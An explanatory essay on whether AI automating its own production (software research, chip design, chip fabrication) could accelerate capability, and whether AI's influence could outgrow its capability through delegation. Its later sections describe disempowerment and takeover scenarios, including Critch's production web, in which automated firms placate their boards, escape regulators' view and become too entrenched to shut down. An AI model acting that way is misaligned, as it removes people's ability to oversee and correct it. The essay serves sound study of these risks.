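# Whether AI that runs its own production forms a self-reinforcing loop, and whether its influence could outgrow its capability

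## What a closed AI production loop is

In a closed AI production loop, AI systems do the work of making and running AI, and the results feed into the next round. Part of such a loop already exists. According to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The larger claim is that AI will come to do all of the work, including mining the ore, and that every stage will then help make the next AI systems better or more plentiful.

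Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described such a loop using robots. If people build the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, and those robots then run the whole supply chain and build more robots, chip factories and data centres, he says "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". The essay *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future* quotes him sceptically, noting that factories have automated a great deal since 1980 without replacing workers one for one with humanoid machines.

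The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence "would be left far behind".

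Good's argument covers only design. Before a better design can be used, somebody has to make the chips, connect them to a power supply and spend months training a model on them. His loop could run by itself only if machines did this work too.

### The AI production stack

The AI production stack is everything it takes to make and run AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sorts most of the stack into three loops (software, chip technology and chip production) but describes that number as somewhat arbitrary. A finer division makes it easier to see what moves between the parts.

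Research uses human or AI labour, computing time and the results of earlier experiments to produce algorithms, code and recipes for training data. Training uses one of those recipes, a large amount of data and a large block of computing time to produce a finished model. A long training run currently lasts three months or more. The model goes to customers, but it also returns to the research stage as labour, by the shortest feedback path in the stack.

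Both stages rely on data centres, which use chips, electricity and cooling equipment to provide computation. The developer has to divide that computation among experiments, training and running finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates these three uses in its equations. The distinction matters because computation used to run an AI researcher can't also be used to test the researcher's ideas.

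Chip design uses engineering knowledge and computation to produce a design for a factory. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, but Forethought expects AI to take it over later than software research. Much of the knowledge is held by specialists outside the AI companies, who teach it to apprentices, and hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

Chip factories, or fabs, use the designs, purified materials, power and complex machinery to make chips. This stage of the stack depends on the fewest companies. Fortune (2025) quotes Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, as saying the supply chain has "many single points of failure". He named TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and ASML, the only maker of a machine that the most advanced fabs depend on. AI has begun to enter this stage through the fabs' supporting systems. Intel (2026) describes a programme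 to move its fabs' utilities and building systems towards full autonomy under AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), with human oversight.

All the other stages depend on power, robots and raw materials. Power stations use fuel or sunlight, plus a lot of equipment, to supply electricity to every other stage. Mines and refineries use machinery, labour and energy to supply silicon, copper and other materials to the stages that build things. Robots require chips, motors, metal and a trained model to control them, and they provide physical labour, some of which can go into making more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and the computation that a dollar of chips buys doubles about every two years.

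The delays differ even more than the rates of improvement. Forethought estimates that a better algorithm reaches the next model within months, while a better chip technology takes many months because a fab has to adopt it and then produce a stock of new chips. Increasing chip production requires new fabs, which take years. Mistakes also cost more further down the stack. *Loop Patterns Across the Stack*, a textbook chapter on automated engineering, points out that software feedback is cheap and bad changes are easy to undo, so engineers can automate more of that work, but a change that ends up in silicon needs much stronger evidence beforehand.

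### Open loops, closed loops and people

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay that borrows its vocabulary from control engineering, uses a paperclip machine to explain what "closed" means. The open-loop version follows its plan whatever happens, so if the wire begins to jam and output halves, it carries on as before. The closed-loop version counts the clips it makes and changes its operation in response, provided somebody designed it to use the count.

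A commenter on the essay usefully narrowed this by requiring that an evaluation come back, meaning some score of how well the output served the goal. A chatbot takes its own earlier words back in as input, but they come without a score, so that alone does not make a closed loop.

A person can also supply the missing connection. If an engineer checks the open-loop machine's count each evening and adjusts the wire feed, she and the machine together form a closed loop. So a closed loop can include people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for this in its model of AI research. One quantity in the model is the boost that better AI would give to research if nothing limited it. Another is the fraction of that boost, between zero and one, that gets through the research pipeline. The fraction can be high even with many humans in the pipeline, as long as they evaluate and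 integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

An AI-complete closed loop is the stricter case, a closed loop through the whole production stack in which AI carries out every stage and no stage needs a person. Here "AI-complete" refers to that coverage, but the term usually describes problems that would take human-level general intelligence to solve. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with "NP-complete", a label for a class of hard problems in computer science, and the slang dictionary entry at Cool Jargon of the Day glosses such a problem as "just too hard". If some stage of the stack is so varied that only a general intelligence could run it, completing the loop would require solving a problem that is AI-complete in this usual sense.

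### Two kinds of return

The closed-loop paperclip machine can correct itself, but to expand production its owner would have to sell the clips and buy more wire and a second machine. Stages of the AI stack can likewise return corrective feedback or resources for growth, and arguments about the loop often confuse the two.

One way AI can feed back into its own production is through resources such as chips, power and money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this works through money. More capable AI raises economic output, part of that output pays for more computation, and using that computation for experiments, training and running models raises capability again. This can happen before the whole economy changes, because a single AI company that earns more can buy more chips and data. The paper treats it as self-evident that this is already happening.

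The other is training feedback, meaning data or reward signals that AI generates while doing a job and that developers can use to improve it. AI research is unusually rich in such feedback because an agent can change a piece of code, run it and soon find out whether the change helped. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback may be slow, noisy and expensive. For robots, another comment under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* suggests that software could predict what the sensors will register a moment later and use the difference between the prediction and the actual reading as the training signal. The same commenter worries about chatbots that learn from their own research. If such a system accepts a false fact and then uses it to filter its future training data, the correction may never reach it.

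A stage of production can return many resources but little useful training data, or the reverse. A power station under AI control would supply a lot of electricity but, when running normally, very little data that a model could learn from. A coding agent's log of passed and failed tests provides no power or chips, but it may be excellent training material. Showing that a stage returns resources therefore doesn't show that it makes AI more capable.

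*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models what happens to growth when AI is used to produce AI. In its model, growth stagnates once the rest of the economy has fully adopted AI, unless the AI sector can replace labour with its own product. If it can, growth continues and wage inequality keeps widening. Until full adoption, the two versions of the model give the same wages, prices and output at any given level of AI productivity, so someone watching only those figures could not tell which version they were living in until quite late.

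### Capability and influence

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Influence is the share of consequential decisions and resources that AI systems direct.

Take a chip factory like Intel's, and suppose that a model recommends settings for the cooling plant while an engineer approves each one. On Monday the management drops the approval step. The model is the same as it was on Friday, so capability has not moved, but the model now directs decisions that used to be the engineer's. Or suppose the management keeps the engineer and installs a far better model. Capability has gone up and influence has stayed where it was, because she still decides. (If she approves every recommendation without looking, the answer is less clear, and any measure of influence has to settle how to count her.)

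Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a related distinction between what AI systems can do and the capacity of people and institutions to control them. They write the gap as a subtraction but admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is only shorthand. Influence and capability also have no common unit, so one can't numerically overtake the other. The claim that influence could "outgrow" capability can be tested if it means that AI systems come to direct more than their gains in ability would explain, as happened in the imaginary factory on Monday.

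### When the loop speeds up

Better AI supplies more research labour, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. A closed loop accelerates only if the first effect is larger than the second.

Economists of innovation have a standard way to write this down, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, which in the simplest reading is the amount of work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Let E be the effective amount of research labour. Then

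dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) attributes values below one to duplicated work and the need for more coordination when twice as many people work at the same time. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Put that into the equation, divide both sides by A, and the growth rate is

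(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Researchers usually express this through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns parameter, which is the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles once. Above one, the fully automated loop accelerates. At exactly one it grows at a steady exponential rate, and below one its growth rate falls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same law and the same ratio. Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes one at the same point but otherwise takes different values, so figures for "r" from different papers are not always comparable.

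Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With r = 1.2, β is about 0.83, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 12%, and the next two doublings take about 10.7 and 9.5 months. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and the next two take about 14.3 and 17 months. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take roughly 48 months in the first case and 87 in the second, compared with 60 if r is exactly one. So a loop with r below one still produces a lot of progress, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

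Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 110 months when r = 1.2. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below one because computation has physical limits. The formula is meant to apply for some period before then.

If A is read as efficiency, the formula describes a growing number of AI workers of the same quality, so Ord prefers to call the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), however, the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability must both exceed one, so a huge workforce of unchanging ability would not be enough. If that is right, testing for acceleration with an r estimated from efficiency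 data alone is too optimistic. Published estimates of r for AI software range from below one to well above it. The formula also holds the stock of chips fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that the condition for acceleration becomes substantially more complicated once earnings are used to buy more chips.

### Three positions

Some writers expect the loop to make AI capability grow faster. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on software, though preliminary and mixed, suggests that automated research could overcome its diminishing returns. Forethought adds that if software alone is not enough, automating chip design and production could still make the combined loop accelerate.

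A different worry is that AI's influence will outgrow its capability. On this view, companies and governments hand authority to AI because it saves money or time, and AI's reach through the infrastructure can keep growing even while the models improve slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one such route, in which transferring consequential authority to AI gradually erodes human agency. They add that delegation alone is not enough to cause this, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

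Sceptics argue that slow physical and human steps hold back the whole loop. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone who has spent more than three years deploying AI in chip factories, estimates that even if humanoid robots came online tomorrow, they would raise the growth of chip manufacturing from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1% over the next two or three years.

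These positions are partly compatible. Slow factories could limit capability while managers keep dropping approval steps, in which case the sceptics and the people worried about influence would both be right. The sceptics do disagree with those who expect capability to accelerate about whether running a power station or a chip factory yields data that improves AI, how much additional computation increases capability, whether the returns around the combined loop exceed one, and whether the supply of chips, power and robots can do without people altogether. In the extreme case, doing without people would mean self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and multiply itself if all humans were gone. The dispute over influence depends more on the historical record, and on whether AI's share of real decisions has so far grown by more than its abilities would explain.

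## The case that the loop speeds up AI capability

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill wrote for Forethought in March 2025, gives the fullest version of this case. An intelligence explosion, as they use the term, is a period in which AI progress becomes very fast because AI systems are building better AI systems. The classic scenario involves software alone. Davidson and his co-authors think improvements in software might be enough, but their more distinctive claim is that acceleration becomes more likely with each further stage AI takes over, first chip design and then chip manufacturing.

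### Three loops and their delays

In the software loop, AI takes over the work of all the technical staff at a company such as OpenAI. It finds better algorithms, better training data and better ways to improve a model after training, and the improved model does the next round of research. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories, to produce more chips. Better or more plentiful chips make it possible to train and run better AI, which then does further work on chips.

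Each loop has a delay that AI can't skip, at least at first. Training a leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into use takes many months, and building a factory takes years. These times vary with the job. Fine-tuning an existing model can take days. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, while an improvement from ASML requires building and installing a new machine before printing can start.

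Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in that order, starting with software. The delays are one reason, since a company in a hurry will automate whatever brings results soonest. Another is that AI companies can generate the training data for software research themselves and watch their own staff do it. Chip designers mostly work at other companies, and their tasks are more varied. Chip production comes last because it involves a huge range of physical jobs and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI. Events so far fit the start of this sequence. By Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

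The faster loops keep running when a slower one joins them. Forethought puts numbers on each stage and calls them very rough.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | All AI research | All research on computing hardware | All labour for building and running chip factories |
| Main delay | About three months | Many months | Years |
| Chance that this loop accelerates alone | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |
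| Chance that it accelerates together with the loops to its left | – | About 75% | About 90% |
| Room for growth in effective compute | About 12 orders of magnitude | About 6 | About 5 |

The slowest loop can also have the best odds, because the odds concern whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. A loop can meet that test even if its first doubling takes a decade. Forethought's companion research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), gives human population as an example. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people meant more farmers and more people to think of better ways to farm.

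### The evidence on software

Researchers estimate the returns parameter r for software by comparing the growth of research effort in a field with the growth in its programs' efficiency. The Forethought note collects estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, of about 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for another class of problem-solving software. Researchers also make AI that can do new things, which raises the estimate, while limited computing power for experiments lowers it. After adjusting for both, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and they consider anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable.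 Both ranges include values above and below one, so a 50% chance of acceleration is a fair reading of them, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Chan and colleagues supported the argument in a September 2026 paper. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought. The paper covers only software, and starts with the size of the workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. An AI agent uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day. So if agents became as good as top researchers and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers,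 give or take a factor of ten. By comparison, the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating again depends on r. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses counts from published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The 90% range lies wholly above one only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The widest of the other ranges runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

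Chan and colleagues then work out what those central estimates would mean. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so under the growth formula each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. They assume that r stays at these levels and that no other bottleneck appears.

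The λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles monthly progress, whereas Ord caps λ at one because researchers get in each other's way. But the result doesn't depend heavily on this value. If λ is one and r stays the same, progress reaches ten times its present speed after about 23 months instead of 17.

The delays are a more serious problem. In the same calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a training run takes three months. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time. He has worked out that if it can't fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity at a fixed date, however large the gain in each round. He expects a very fast period to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. Chan and colleagues suggest avoiding some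 of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after training, but admit that it is unclear how far this can go.

Ho and Whitfill are less confident in their estimates than others' use of them might suggest. Papers on language models leave out ideas that came from computer vision, for instance, and the method assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. They also made another estimate from OpenAI's spending on computation and its staff numbers. In natural logarithms, computation grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. With two-thirds of the weight on computation, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. This estimate leaves out the outside research that OpenAI draws on. If academic research has grown more slowly, as they suspect, the true r is higher.

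All of these values also assume that AI researchers can make progress without more computing power for their experiments. If labour can only partly replace computing power, in the proportions that Ho and Whitfill take as a baseline, each value falls to a third of its size, which puts all of them below one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies.

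Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They note that existing estimates come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which could make them too low. Chan and colleagues conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the existing evidence, and that the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level needed to set one off but are probably getting close. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that an explosion will happen. Ho and Whitfill would like experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

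### The evidence on chips

The history of computer chips supports acceleration more strongly. Forethought reports that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of the computation that a dollar buys. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Benjamin Todd's article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives figures that allow a rough check. Research effort on semiconductors has grown about 18-fold since 1971, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip grew about a million-fold between 1971 and 2011, or 20 doublings. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Todd's own headline figure is lower, at roughly a fivefold gain, or about two and a half doublings, for each doubling of investment. It is based on an economic measure of productivity instead of a count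 of transistors. Both figures are well above one doubling of output per doubling of input.

Forethought adjusts the r of five before applying it to AI. It guesses that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which brings r down to three. Better chips let a company train smarter AI as well as run more of it, which might double r to about six. Forethought then lowers r to perhaps four because the easiest ideas run out. It lowers the figure again, without saying by how much, because many experts think the present kind of chip is approaching its limits, and concludes that r is still "comfortably above 1".

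A 65% chance seems low given such a favourable r. The reason may be doubt about whether extra computation makes AI much more intelligent, which the history of chip prices can't resolve. If it doesn't, the chip loops are weak however cheap chips become. The doubling from three to six assumes that extra computation does have this effect, and is the least secure step in the estimate.

Robots have never built a chip factory by themselves, so Forethought has no history to go on for chip production and argues from first principles. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, including twice as many robots, so r starts at one. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, r goes above one. Scarce materials could push it back down, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Applied to the whole economy, the same reasoning leads to what Forethought and others call an industrial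 explosion. The argument depends heavily on the premise that robots can do every job in the supply chain. The 80% applies only once that is true, and doesn't account for how likely it is. The other odds also assume full automation.

### Why adding loops raises the odds

The loops reinforce each other because effective compute depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip quality. Suppose that one doubling of research effort yields 0.6 doublings each of software efficiency and chip quality. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but their product would double 1.2 times, so the two together would accelerate. Forethought therefore adds the r values of the loops that are running and checks whether the total is above one.

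This lets us check whether the combined odds make sense. If the loops' chances were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that software or chip technology accelerates by itself, and a 96.5% chance that at least one of the three loops does. The chance that the loops accelerate when combined would be at least as high. Forethought gives lower figures, 75% and 90%, because it expects that if one loop fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For example, all three would be weaker if humans are already close to the point where more intelligence stops helping with research. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, though this doesn't show that the inputs are right.

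### Paying for chips out of earnings

Forethought's chip loops are about what AI does for the chip industry, and 80,000 Hours explains how expanding the stock of chips could pay for itself. A chip costs about $2 an hour to run. Todd suggests that if it could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and the owner could spend the difference on more chips. Companies use about half of their chips to run models and half to train them. Doubling the stock therefore allows twice as many AI workers, and the extra training also makes each worker better, so revenue could more than double. Todd thinks the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the software loop, but he expects it to take years, while the software loop might take months.

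Todd thinks the loop may already be running. Leading AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold each year, and their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. That fits his account, but revenue could also have outpaced computing power because algorithms improved or because many customers were buying AI for the first time. The companies haven't paid for their chips entirely out of earnings, either. By his figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised roughly $94 billion from investors by October 2025. That money came from outside the loop, and such funding could stop if investors changed their minds.

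Todd also names forces that could shrink the margin. Competition between AI companies could push the price of an hour's work down towards the $2. Extra AI workers could become less useful once everyone has "100 PhDs checking every tiny decision", unless robots give them physical work to do. He doesn't think these forces have been strong enough so far to cancel the gains. Electricity is a firmer limit. Todd estimates that AI data centres use about 1% of electricity, so seven more doublings would take their use past everything power stations generate today.

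### How far the loops could go

A loop that accelerates but soon reaches a ceiling wouldn't change much. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate such ceilings in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, leaving human constraints aside.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* assesses the possible gains from software by comparing AI with people. It estimates that a human learns everything in a lifetime on about 10^24 brain operations, and assumes that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would need 10^29 operations to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude. The paper estimates that better data and better algorithms than the brain's could save another 4 to 12 orders, for a total of 9 to 17. The midpoint is 13, the figure in the summary, though the main text gives 12. That difference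 is small compared with the range, whose top is 100 million times its bottom. The method also treats a computer operation as equivalent to a brain operation, which the paper acknowledges is only a rough guide.

Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. Current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit, implies a maximum of about 3 × 10^19, so efficiency could improve by roughly six orders of magnitude. The present kind of chip can achieve only about two of these, and the rest would need technology that doesn't exist yet.

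Energy is the constraint on chip production. At the time of the estimate, AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow chip production to grow by about five orders of magnitude, and capturing all of the sun's output would allow nine more.

It is less certain how much these totals would raise ability. Forethought estimates that the 13 orders of magnitude from software would amount to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that chip technology would add about two more, if effective compute keeps raising capability at the recent rate. It also suggests, as a theoretical limit and not a prediction, that effective compute could double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. For comparison, it notes that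 fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number in days.

### When a speed-up fades

Progress would jump when AI first took over a loop, whatever the value of r, because AI workers would far outnumber the people they joined. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites estimates that software progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, and calls them very speculative. Chip specialists said in interviews that they thought if an AI designed chips 100 times as fast as people, hardware progress could be two to four times as fast over the following year. Chip production would probably get the smallest jump, since new factories would still take years to build.

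If r is below one, the jump fades, but perhaps slowly. In the earlier example, with an r of 0.8 and a doubling time of 12 months, if automation suddenly made progress ten times as fast, the next doubling would take just over a month and later ones would gradually lengthen. Doublings would take close to 12 months again only after about four and a half years, when the software would be about 8,000 times as good. This estimate is generous because it assumes that neither training runs nor a shortage of chips slows progress. Still, a loop could transform AI even if it fails the test for acceleration, so the case for a large burst of progress is stronger than the case for progress that keeps accelerating itself.

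Forethought describes three courses it considers fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, which continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots make the chips. Progress then speeds up until effective compute doubles in months or less. In the bumpy one, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and the chip loops take over later. An observer during the slowdown could easily conclude that the explosion had failed. In the rapid one, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking before the software gains run out.

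None of the odds account for people deciding to slow things down. Forethought sets aside regulation and conflict, and says these make acceleration less likely but doesn't estimate by how much. This is a large omission because some of the people who take the argument most seriously want governments to intervene. Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs inside data centres.

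## The case that AI's influence outruns its capability

All the estimates of an accelerating loop assume that AI keeps getting better. The argument about influence assumes only that other firms do what the imaginary chip factory did when its management dropped an approval step. Anyone making this argument has to explain why thousands of managers would make that choice, and why they might be unable to reverse it later.

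### The production web

The best-known version of this argument is a set of short stories in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the stories, companies automate themselves one profitable step at a time until people have lost control of the economy.

The first story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some quarrels. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it, some replace their chief executives with it, and firms that hold back begin to fall behind their competitors.

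In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms close deals faster and handle more at once, so they trade more and more with each other. The early ones include companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Eventually these firms can supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web, which can operate without outside companies. One member builds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software, and within a few years most of the firms have retired their human workers on generous terms.

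For a while people live well, because the web sells them many goods cheaply. But the firms stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and settle their accounts in digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only placating them. Lawyers also struggle to make a case, because antitrust policy focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the web's facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. In Critch's ending, the firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

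Capability grows in this story, which begins with a new algorithm and later has the software improve itself. In between, though, firms mostly just adopt software that does ordinary business tasks about as well as a competent manager. The story therefore illustrates influence growing much faster than capability, rather than influence growing alone. It also doesn't explain where the web gets the chips it would need to replace its own computers.

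Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are spending and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them to survive.

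All the versions end the same way because competition corrects any departure from the path. A firm that keeps its slower human managers loses business until it automates or closes. In control-engineering terms, this is a closed loop that steers towards faster production. Critch compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He concludes that fixing or closing a single company wouldn't be enough, and that somebody would also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

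One sympathetic reader doubts an assumption in almost all of the essay's scenarios, that a large part of the economy reliably makes the most efficient change available. He objects that companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may rebel. The objection is especially strong for infrastructure. An electricity grid usually has one operator in each region, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A grid operator or ASML could therefore keep its human managers without quickly losing customers to a rival.

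### When institutions stop needing people

Critch's stories don't explain why nobody inside the system would steer it back towards human needs. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, offers a general explanation. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people bargaining power even where their legal rights are weak. If AI does the work, institutions can function without most people and have one less reason to look after them. This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots to seize power.

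Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how the paper traces the process through three parts of society. In the economy, people first lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may learn to exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy without democratic participation. Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to resist. Someone without an income has less political leverage, and a state that doesn't need her taxes has less reason to protect her income.

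Tom Davidson, whose Forethought papers make the case for acceleration, finds the point about culture especially good. He writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive to survive, but that if AI did the work, a culture that harmed its members could still prosper. He also accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, which some writers call the intelligence curse. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil money to neglect their populations. Norway has a lot of oil but hasn't neglected its population, so institutions that were already strong may prevent this.

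Jedlička thinks this kind of scenario unfolds too smoothly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition and open conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects reversals and sudden breaks, some before the technology arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming. His argument is a reason to doubt a steady decline, but he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, so it's unclear where a less steady course would end.

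### Copies and delegated decisions

It helps to break AI's influence into factors:

AI-directed work = output per copy × number of copies × share of decisions delegated

The first factor, a proxy for capability, is how much work one running copy of a model can do. The last is the fraction of that work in which the model's decision takes effect without human approval.

Suppose the firms in an industry make 500,000 purchases a day. They run 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy handles 50 purchases a day and decides 10% of them alone. AI then directs 5,000 purchases a day, or 1% of the total. A year later, the firms run 3,000 copies of the same model and let each decide 20% of its purchases alone. AI now directs 30,000 purchases a day, six times as many, even though the model is no more capable. The increase comes from tripling the number of copies and doubling the share of purchases they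 decide alone.

AI's share of all purchases has also risen sixfold, to 6%, provided that the new copies took over purchases people used to handle. If the extra 100,000 purchases were new business, the total would be 600,000 and AI's share would be 5%. The count also treats every purchase as equal, but one decision about whether to disconnect a city from the grid matters more than a year of stationery orders. An accurate measure would have to weight decisions by their consequences.

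At fixed capability, this growth has a limit. With 10,000 copies and full delegation, AI would direct all 500,000 purchases, a hundred times the original number, and its share could not rise further. Influence can outgrow capability as long as humans still have decisions to hand over, and that period might be long enough to matter a great deal.

The factors also affect each other. Managers delegate more readily to a better model, so greater capability may itself cause a rise in delegation. Showing that influence had outgrown capability would require evidence that managers were now delegating decisions to AI that the previous model could have handled just as well.

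### What pushes delegation up and keeps it there

Competition can lead firms to delegate more to an AI model even if the model stays the same. Imagine a firm whose managers check every deal its AI proposes, which takes a day. While its rivals also take a day, the delay costs about $5 a deal in lost business. The managers catch a $20,000 mistake once in every thousand deals, so checking saves $20 a deal and the firm keeps doing it. Then the rivals start answering within a minute, customers leave, and the delay costs $50 a deal. The firm now does better by dropping the check. If some of the damage from mistakes falls on outsiders, as it would in a blackout, the firm has even less reason to keep checking.

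The number of copies can grow without new research, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then run it on every suitable chip it can buy or rent. If AI earnings pay for more chips, as Todd's account of the chip loop suggests, the number can grow quickly. In the fastest of Critch's stories, machines also copy factories, and each factory builds five more a day until its resources run out. But the automated organisations in that story also run their own AI research programmes, so it is weak evidence of how far influence could spread if the models didn't improve.

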